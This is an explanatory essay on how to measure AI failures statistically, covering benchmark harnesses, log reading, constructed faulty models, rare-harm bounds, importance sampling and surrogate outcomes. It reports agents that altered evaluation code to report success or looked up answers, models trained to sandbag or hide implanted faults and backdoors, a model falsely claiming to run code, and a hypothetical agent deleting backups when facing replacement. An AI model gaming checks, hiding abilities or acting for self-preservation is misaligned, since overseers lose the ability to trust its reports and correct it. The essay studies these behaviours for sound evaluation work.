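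Real set-ups can differ by more than that. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two different harnesses (the software that presents tasks to the model and passes back its actions). On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with the harness the foundation uses for every developer's models and 99.9% with one that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. More runs would not have closed the 37-point gap. Anyone comparing Astra with a competitor needs the score from the foundation's usual harness, but a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features may care more about the other score.

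Scoring rules can matter as much. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, and the two higher figures are far above that.

Smaller details can also change a result. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, left out a noughts-and-crosses test for two models because the models often ran out of time, and their scores could differ significantly between a faster and a slower computer. A medical laboratory has to use the same assay to compare two readings. AI testers likewise need to fix the harness, the limits, the grader's instructions and the rule for cheating before they see any scores, and to publish them with the result.

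### Reading the logs

A fixed protocol can still produce the same wrong score every time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should also read the logs, which record each step taken by an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser. Logs have revealed that some agents looked up the answers online and others changed the evaluation code to report success. They have also revealed scores that were too low. For example, a scoring bug in one set of software tasks led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

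Kirgis and colleagues tried the method with results from 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers under a written company policy. An agent gets credit for a task only if it succeeds on all five attempts, so an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would get credit about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. AI judges then read the logs and assessed whether the benchmark should have accepted the agent's answer, and the researchers checked each question by hand.

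Errors were found in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the company policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those two averages imply that the agents scored only 1.6% on the tasks that the researchers removed. Removing tasks that the agents almost never completed would raise the average even if those tasks were sound but difficult, so the conclusion depends on the manual check. Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had already found many of the same errors, which gives the check some independent support.

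The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break company policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models had roughly equal benchmark scores, so an airline that looked only at the scores would have missed this difference.

An AI judge that reads logs can be wrong, so Kirgis and colleagues ask evaluators to compare its labels with human labels, preferably on logs the evaluators did not use when writing the judge's instructions. This comparison amounts to a small phase 2 study of the judge.

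### Building a known case

In phase 2, medical researchers compare people who have cancer with people who don't. AI researchers rarely have confirmed cases of a hidden fault, so they construct some. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They worked as follows:

1. They chose 14 faults and described each one. The list includes flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.
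2. They taught the model each fault in two ways. One version trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the fault while the rest were ordinary. The other trained on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having the fault.
3. They trained the models not to admit the fault when asked, again in two ways. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.
4. They checked that the fault had taken hold. Each model responded to 50 situations likely to bring it out, and an AI judge rated the responses from 0 to 10. All 56 models showed their fault more strongly than the original Llama did.
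5. They gave the models to an investigator that did not know which fault to look for.

The fourth step matters because a model without the intended fault does not count as a case. Kane and colleagues used AuditBench models built on a smaller base model. They first checked how clearly each one showed its intended fault, and kept only seven.

A phase 2 study needs non-cases as well as cases. Taylor and colleagues, who mostly worked at the UK AI Security Institute, built models of both kinds to study sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by doing badly on purpose. Each faulty model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a secret password, which showed that it had the ability. Each fault-free model could score no more than five percentage points below the model it came from. Two of the three fault-free models in the final study had harmless oddities,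 such as switching languages halfway through their reasoning, so the testers had to distinguish odd behaviour from sandbagging.

### Results of blind tests

The AuditBench investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the model, sometimes with extra tools, and then made ten guesses about the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigation 16 times for each model and set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to generate varied prompts.

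A single audit might miss a fault that repeated runs would find. One model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in eight of 16 using a tool that reads a model's internal activity. A company that ran the better audit once would therefore still have had an even chance of missing the fault. This result may also overstate how well the tool works, because the model was one of 12 that the team had set aside for developing its tools.

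These success rates do not account for false alarms, because every AuditBench model had a fault and wrong guesses were not penalized. Taylor and colleagues gave human testers two sandbagging models and three fault-free ones. The testers spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase and had another 80 hours in the second, when they could also retrain the models.

A third kind of test is Microsoft's scanner for backdoors, which are faults that appear only when the input contains a hidden trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner did well on backdoors that always produce the same output.

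| Test | Faulty models | Fault-free models | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 56 | None | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 56 | None | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, without retraining | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with retraining | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed-output backdoors | 41 | 13 | 36 | 0 |

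The human testers classified one model in five correctly at first and two in five after retraining, catching a different faulty model each time. Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to estimate detection rates from so few models. Finding one fault out of two is compatible with almost any sensitivity, and even after three false alarms on three sound models, the true specificity could be as high as 63%. The experiment does show that a capable team can spend weeks on a handful of models and still clear a faulty one while suspecting all the sound ones.

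The scanner's figures are better but still imprecise. Its sensitivity is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 96%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 21%.

Larger collections exist for simpler systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provided sets of image-recognition models for TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. *Cassandra* (2020) describes two of these sets, one of 200 models and one of 1,000, each half faulty and half clean. NIST kept other models secret and tested competitors' detectors on them, so nobody could tune a detector to the final test. With 500 faulty models, researchers can estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about three points, but all the models in these two sets classified traffic signs. In the programme's final report,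 *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues found that a technique that worked on images often failed on language.

### Implanted faults and natural ones

Researchers who implant a fault by training a model on thousands of examples of one odd behaviour can leave other traces in the model. A test that detects the fault through those traces might miss the same behaviour in a model that developed it during ordinary training. The same objection applies to medical studies that ask healthy volunteers to feign illness.

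Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* gives evidence of such traces. The group compared several collections of constructed models with their originals and found that most had become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. Some AuditBench models also repeated their training material. Across 18,584 responses from versions trained on invented documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional company or AI system in those documents. In a sample of 300 of these responses, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the question, which suggests that about 6% of all responses contained an irrelevant mention.

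One of AuditBench's creators replied that Arcadia had tested the smaller Qwen versions, which the AuditBench team had trained in an unusual format and hardly used. The main results came from the Llama versions. Another commenter thought that several of the measured declines were small, or were to be expected in a model trained to be poetic or flattering. These replies weaken the claim of general damage more than the finding about leaks. Another group of researchers reported in the same discussion that a tool built to draw out leaked material had raised the average detection rate on AuditBench to 73%, higher than any tool in the original study. If so, part of a high score on AuditBench may come from finding leftover training text, which a naturally faulty model would not contain.

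Researchers can investigate the objection by implanting the same fault in different ways. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. But the faults were stronger in some versions than in others, and a stronger fault is easier to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of that difference. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods to make 61 models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried four techniques for reading a quirk from a model's internal activity.

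The techniques' success still varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the base model. One method worked the quirk into the data the developer had used for the model's later training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. Quirks were often harder to detect in these models than in the usual kind, and generally harder still in another 96 models that learned a quirk from a different model's answers. Apart from this tendency for realistic models to be harder, Szablewski and colleagues found no ranking of training methods that held across quirks, techniques and base models. Researchers therefore can't correct for realistic training as simply as they could if it always halved the detection rate.

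The same caution applies to Microsoft's scanner, whose first step is to get a model to reproduce fragments of the data that taught it the fault. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried that step on a model with a different backdoor, triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one response in 512 was related to the backdoor. This suggests that the 88% may not hold for other kinds of backdoor, although it was not a trial of the whole scanner.

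Comparison with naturally arising faults is a more direct check, and Kane and colleagues attempted it. Their method retrains a small fraction of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily. They measure this with the ratio

*R* = (score for the behaviour after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

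Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish the faulty twins from the controls in the five pairs built from Qwen3-8B. After the researchers retrained 5% of the weights, the faulty twin showed more of the behaviour than the control in every pair.

They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. Nobody had implanted this fault. Another team had discovered it with a large automated search. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Google's Gemma3-27b-it, which expresses apparent distress in long conversations, from two models that do not.

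One method has worked on both implanted and natural faults, which is the kind of evidence needed to answer the objection, but there is little of this evidence so far. The researchers knew about both natural faults in advance and did not establish how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm. The method's settings are also uncertain. Gemma needed 15 to 25% of the trainable weights in one experiment, while 5% was enough in another. A proper phase 2 study would fix the fraction and the threshold first, then apply them to models the researchers had not yet examined.

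Natural faults also complicate the fault-free group, because researchers do not know every fault a model has. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop vulnerabilities by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit some of these as if they were planted backdoors. A detector that flags a supposedly clean model may therefore have found a real fault that nobody planted.

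### From constructed cases to ordinary models

Constructed cases are most useful for comparing tests. If two tests examine the same models blind, a difference in their results cannot come from one having easier cases. Twins can also expose a test that reacts to an irrelevant feature, because the test will flag a control that has that feature. A test that misses strong implanted faults probably has a serious problem, but Taylor and colleagues note that a fault they trained in directly may be harder to detect than one that arises by accident.

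A detection rate measured on models built with a known fault is weaker evidence about the models a company will test. The rate may differ for faults that arise in other ways, and the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a scanner catches 88% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If half the models tested are faulty, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one released model in 100 has the fault, about 15% are correct, and the company would need some other way to confirm each alarm.

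Researchers can narrow the first uncertainty by testing several kinds of implant, reporting the worst result along with the average, and adding natural cases as people discover them. They can add natural cases of flattery and of false claims about running code, because ordinary models already show both. If no ordinary model has yet shown a fault, researchers have no natural case to compare with the implanted one.

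## What calculation can show about rare or unseen harm

When no ordinary model has yet shown a fault, testers may have only clean results to report. How much these results prove depends on how many there are and how rare the harm would be, and a short calculation relates the two.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its conversations, and a tester samples *n* of them independently. The chance that none of them contains a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives

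*p* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

A drug trial with no deaths among 300 patients is still compatible with a death rate of 1%. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 | 6,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
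| 10 million | 0.00003%, or 1 in 3.3 million | 0.3, or about two a week |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a company that has seen no failures in 500 trials cannot rule out thousands of failures a day.

The rule assumes independent trials, but test prompts often come from a few templates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) corrects for this the way statisticians correct for pupils being grouped in schools. If 500 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they are equivalent to about 147 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. Kaur works at the research arm of a security company, APIsec. The paper claims no new mathematics, and readers can check its main figures with a calculator.

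Testers also need to report what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's results for its Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those responses were judged more harmful than a refusal. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which matters more to users.

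### Clean results as evidence

The rule of three gives the highest plausible failure rate. A decision-maker may also want to know how far a clean result should change their mind. Suppose they are unsure whether a model's failure rate is a worrying *p*₁ or an acceptable *p*₀. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result under the first rate divided by its chance under the second. For *n* clean trials it is

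[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*.

Multiplying the odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Kaur compares each failure rate with half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, a model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing every trial, compared with 77% for a model that fails 0.05% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.59 / 0.77, or 0.77. If someone initially thought the two rates equally likely, seeing a model pass every trial would lower their estimate of the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

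The same test is much more informative about common failures. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 138 clean trials halve the odds that it is 1%, and 520 divide them by about 14.

| Failure rate, compared with half that rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
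| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column applies depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is risky, and considers releasing a risky model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, should want those odds to fall a hundredfold. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, which is enough at a failure rate of 1% but less than a quarter of what the regulator needs at 0.1%.

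A single failure can be reassuring if more were expected. In 520 trials, a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. Seeing only one failure therefore multiplies the odds of the lower rate against the higher one by about seven. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure instead raises the odds of the higher rate by about half.

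### Long runs without failure

Engineers had this problem with safety-critical software decades ago. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a test without failures could contribute to showing that software was this reliable. Suppose that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that an observer with no other knowledge starts by treating every rate as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

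*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It has a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

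The same calculation works with conversations instead of hours. If a model has no failures in 10 million test conversations and then has a million conversations a day after release, it has an even chance of failing for the first time within ten days. This assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

An observer with other reasons for confidence can expect a longer run without failure. But Littlewood and Strigini show that most of the confidence must then come from those reasons rather than from the test. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins.

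A developer's track record might justify such a belief. If all of its first *n* products met the standard, and the observer again starts with no other knowledge, the next product has a (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) chance of meeting it. After five successes, that chance is 86%. The formula also assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. The same doubt applies to new AI models, because a new training method can make a model quite unlike its predecessors.

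In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier work. The limit depends on how much testing people can do, and faster computers had made much longer tests possible. With enough trials, the main doubts become those about the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each output is correct. If an AI judge recognises only a share *s* of failures, the rule of three becomes 3 / (*sn*), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the bound. Even 10 million clean trials set no bound on a kind of harm that the judge never recognises.

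### Oversampling the risky cases

Testers can learn more from a given number of trials by testing risky situations more often than users meet them, then correcting for the difference. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns dangerous chemistry, and a tester with 10,000 trials spends half of them on such conversations. If those 5,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate among chemistry conversations is below 0.06%. Chemistry then accounts for fewer than 0.6 failures per million conversations overall. With random sampling, the tester would need 5 million trials without a failure to establish the same limit.

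The tester has to know the one-in-1,000 share, and the test conversations must resemble those of real users who ask about chemistry. The gain also applies only to chemistry. For all other subjects, the remaining 5,000 trials bound the failure rate at 0.06%, or 600 per million.

Statisticians call this method importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with introducing it for the inputs to language models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it for the outputs. A model may answer the same question safely thousands of times and harmfully once. They estimate how often it does so in three steps:

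1. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. To do this, they find the average difference in the model's internal activity between unsafe and safe examples, and add that difference while the copy writes.
2. They sample *k* answers from the altered copy, and an AI judge marks the harmful ones.
3. They give each harmful answer a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. The sum of the weights divided by *k* is the estimated harm rate.

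Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered copy does so half the time. Of 500 answers sampled from the copy, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimated rate for the original is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably contain no harmful ones.

Angell and colleagues tried the method on five small open models with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The method generally matched the rates from this brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. Because the brute-force rates came from only 10,000 samples per request, the comparison is a poor check on estimates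 far below one in 10,000.

Each estimate applies to one exact wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated harm rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Testers also need the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for closed models. The altered copy must also readily produce the kinds of harm the original would. If the original has a rare failing that the alteration does not make more common, a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

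*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses. It starts with randomly generated prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe responses, tries variations on them, and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent one in 10,000 of the original distribution. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to study responses that were too long or repetitive.

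This approach works only for harms that come in degrees, because each round searches for something slightly worse than the last. A backdoor triggered only by an exact password has no milder version to guide the search. The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

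Engineers estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records by studying how the largest floods grow as the record gets longer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method to test questions. They measure the probability that the model's answer to each question shows the harmful behaviour, then look at how the highest probability rises as they add questions.

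Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in questions. Suppose the worst of 100 questions draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 100. The natural logarithm has halved, from −9.2 to −4.6. If it halves again, to −2.3, the worst of 10,000 questions will draw a harmful answer 10% of the time. After another halving, the worst of 100,000 will do so 32% of the time. In practice, the researchers fit a straight line to −ln(−ln *p*) against the logarithm of the number of questions, using the ten highest probabilities *p* in the test.

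Researchers tried this method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of up to 1,000 questions, they predicted the highest probability of a harmful output among up to 90,000 questions. The prediction was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any question would succeed more than half the time.

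These forecasts are useful, but they reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. A large deployment would require going several orders of magnitude further, and a line fitted to ten points becomes less reliable the further it extends.

Angell and colleagues improved one part of the method by replacing the single harmful sentence with their own estimates of the overall harm rate. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and did so well. But the set contained 25 wordings of each request and they split it at random, so most requests would have had wordings in both groups. This makes the result weak evidence about new kinds of requests.

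### Circumstances absent from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when this is false. Suppose a coding agent would delete a company's backups only if it had administrator access and had read that the company planned to replace it. If no test gives the agent such access, the behaviour will not appear in testing, and the tester will have no trend to extrapolate and no examples to reweight.

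Kaur states formally that finding no failures on one distribution of inputs sets no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester can justify an assumption that connects the two. All the failures could come from inputs that the test almost never samples but users often send. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

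### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

Testers may also choose the right situation and still not find out what a model can do in it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Breaking into a computer during a test shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions, more tools or further training.

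Their main example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory bugs. Another team gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Repeating the original test thousands of times would not have revealed this ability, because the rule of three applies only to the set-up tested.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list what a developer has to assume before treating a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety. The testers must have thought of every route to harm. Their test tasks must be easier than the dangerous task, so that a model able to do the dangerous task would also pass the test. The testers must also have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and to halt development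 when the defence is inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept an exception for misuse. A company worried about criminals needs to know only what criminals could get the model to do, and its testers may have advantages over them, such as being able to retrain the model. The testers lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights, because criminals can then retrain the model too.

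Kaur's analysis suggests a broader reply, although it does not address their paper. A failed attempt to bring out an ability is good evidence if the same attempt would probably have succeeded on a model that had it. Doctors treat a negative test result in the same way, with the likelihood ratio

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Suppose a team of testers succeeds with 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt then divides the odds that a new model is risky by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts in the earlier comparison between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the team instead succeeds with 85% of acceptable models, a failed attempt cuts the odds by only a third. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. An attempt counts as one trial even if it includes 100 prompts, because an expert chooses each prompt based on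 the previous answers.

Testers can measure such rates on models whose condition they know, such as constructed cases. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool had a 58% success rate. Even if it never raised a false alarm, one run that found nothing would only reduce the odds that the model has the problem to 42% of their previous level. The regulator above would need a much larger reduction.

This reply works only as far as the new model resembles the known ones. A model that deliberately underperforms may hide an ability better than any known model does. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that retraining cannot bring out a skill that no human has, because nobody can write the training examples. Their argument is therefore convincing for a model more capable than any the testers have practised on. It is too strong when the task is familiar and the model is much like earlier ones, because skilled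 testers' failure to bring out an ability can then be substantial evidence that the model lacks it. The lower bound also needs some care, because some agents in Kirgis and colleagues' logs had looked up the answers, and passing that way does not prove the ability.

### Two imperfect tests and no reference standard

All these calculations require someone to recognise a failure when it occurs. For some behaviours there is no agreed way to do so, as when the three urologists disagreed about which flags mattered. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that researchers can sometimes estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without a reference standard, by applying both tests to two populations with different rates of the condition. Statisticians call this a latent class model because it treats the true condition as a hidden class.

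Suppose two AI judges, A and B, check 1,000 notes from each of two clinics for unsafe omissions.

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 365 | 135 | 85 | 415 |
| Clinic 2 | 81 | 99 | 89 | 731 |

The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each judge and the share of unsafe notes in each clinic. Each row provides three independent numbers, because the fourth follows from the total, so the two rows provide just enough data. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the unsafe shares, and let *J* be a judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one.

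- Judge A flags 50% of notes in clinic 1 and 18% in clinic 2. If the judge is equally accurate in both, the gap must come from the unsafe shares, so *J*_A(*u*₁ − *u*₂) = 0.32. Judge B flags 45% and 17%, so *J*_B(*u*₁ − *u*₂) = 0.28.
- If the judges' flags in clinic 1 were unrelated, both would flag 0.50 × 0.45, or 22.5%, of the notes. They both flag 36.5%. If their errors are independent, the extra 14 points arise only because some notes are unsafe and others safe, so *J*_A*J*_B*u*₁(1 − *u*₁) = 0.14. The same calculation for clinic 2 gives 0.0504.

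In the solution, 50% of notes are unsafe in clinic 1 and 10% in clinic 2, with *J*_A = 0.8 and *J*_B = 0.7. Together with the flag rates, these values give A a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and B a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In a second, mirror-image solution, both judges are wrong more often than right. Researchers discard it by assuming that the judges do better than chance.

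The method fails when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of unsafe notes contain an omission that neither judge can recognise, and both judges treat these notes as they treat safe ones. If 62.5% of notes in clinic 1 and 12.5% in clinic 2 were unsafe, the expected counts would be exactly those in the table. The judges' true sensitivities would be 74% and 66%, but the calculation would still give 90% and 80%. No analysis of these counts can show whether the judges share this blind spot, and adding a third judge who also has it would not help.

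AI judges probably share blind spots, since Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer. Littlewood and Strigini explain why even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard and another program is more likely to fail on it too. Researchers who use latent class models should therefore choose tests that work in different ways. They might pair an AI judge with a search of hospital records for patients who came back with complications, although both would miss some omissions.

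### A web of predictions

Kearns's checks on mathematics benchmarks are examples of construct validation, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955 for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Researchers start with a theory of what they want to measure, derive predictions about the scores, and check as many as they can.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) explains the approach with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. Its scores should correlate with psychiatrists' diagnoses and help predict later depressive episodes, and its questions should cover the whole condition. A 1982 review found that the questions fully covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria then in use, partly covered two, and left out agitation.

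Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to test medical AI benchmarks in the same way, using patient records. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years, 60% relied on benchmarks made from medical exams. If such a benchmark measures diagnostic skill, models that score well on it should diagnose real patients well. In their first experiments with clinical data, Alaa and colleagues found significant gaps in the validity of popular benchmarks.

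For an evaluation of deception, the theory might predict that a model trained to deceive will score higher than an otherwise identical honest model. Scores should fall when lying offers no advantage, and they should not depend much on the model's factual knowledge. They should also agree with the results of a different kind of deception test. If any of these predictions fails, there is reason to doubt the evaluation, though the theory could be wrong instead. An evaluation that passes them all has much better support than one that merely looks sensible, and researchers can check most of them without waiting for a deceptive model to cause harm.

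These checks do not give an error rate. An evaluation that catches 90% of deceptive models and one that catches 60% could both satisfy every prediction, so a developer could not tell from the predictions alone which one it had. If both have a specificity of 90%, a pass on the first divides the odds of deception by 9, while a pass on the second divides them by only 2.25.

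## Randomised trials that measure a substitute for the harm

A randomised trial can measure an effect that a set of related predictions can only suggest. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model, so they can attribute a large enough difference in results to the model. But they can't run a trial in which some participants build a weapon. To study severe harms, they have to measure something safer instead, and the trial's value depends on how closely that substitute tracks the harm.

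### When a substitute is good enough

A trial of a blood-pressure drug can count strokes, which takes years, or use blood pressure as a surrogate outcome, which takes weeks. According to *Informed decision-making*, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a surrogate can replace the true outcome, such as strokes, only if a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome.

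*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four conditions. The treatment must affect the outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet: the surrogate must carry the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If *T* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, then

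P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

In the example, patients with the same blood pressure should have the same risk of a stroke whether or not they took the drug. If those on the drug have more strokes, the drug is affecting the risk in a way that the surrogate doesn't capture.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, is the standard warning against relying on a substitute measure. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. The investigators gave patients the drugs, kept those whose irregular beats subsided, and randomly assigned them to continue on a drug or switch to a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had suppressed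 irregular beats in all of these patients, yet they more than doubled the death rate. They could set off fatal heart rhythms themselves, and counting irregular beats did not reveal that danger.

A chatbot update could fail in the same way. Suppose it halves the share of unsafe replies to medical questions but makes people trust the chatbot so much that they stop seeing doctors. The safety score would improve while patients came to more harm.

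Few surrogates meet Prentice's fourth condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes his criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. A surrogate can also be valid for one treatment but not for another. In a trial of AI assistance, the model is the treatment, so a surrogate that was valid for last year's model may not be valid for this year's.

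### Novices in a biology laboratory

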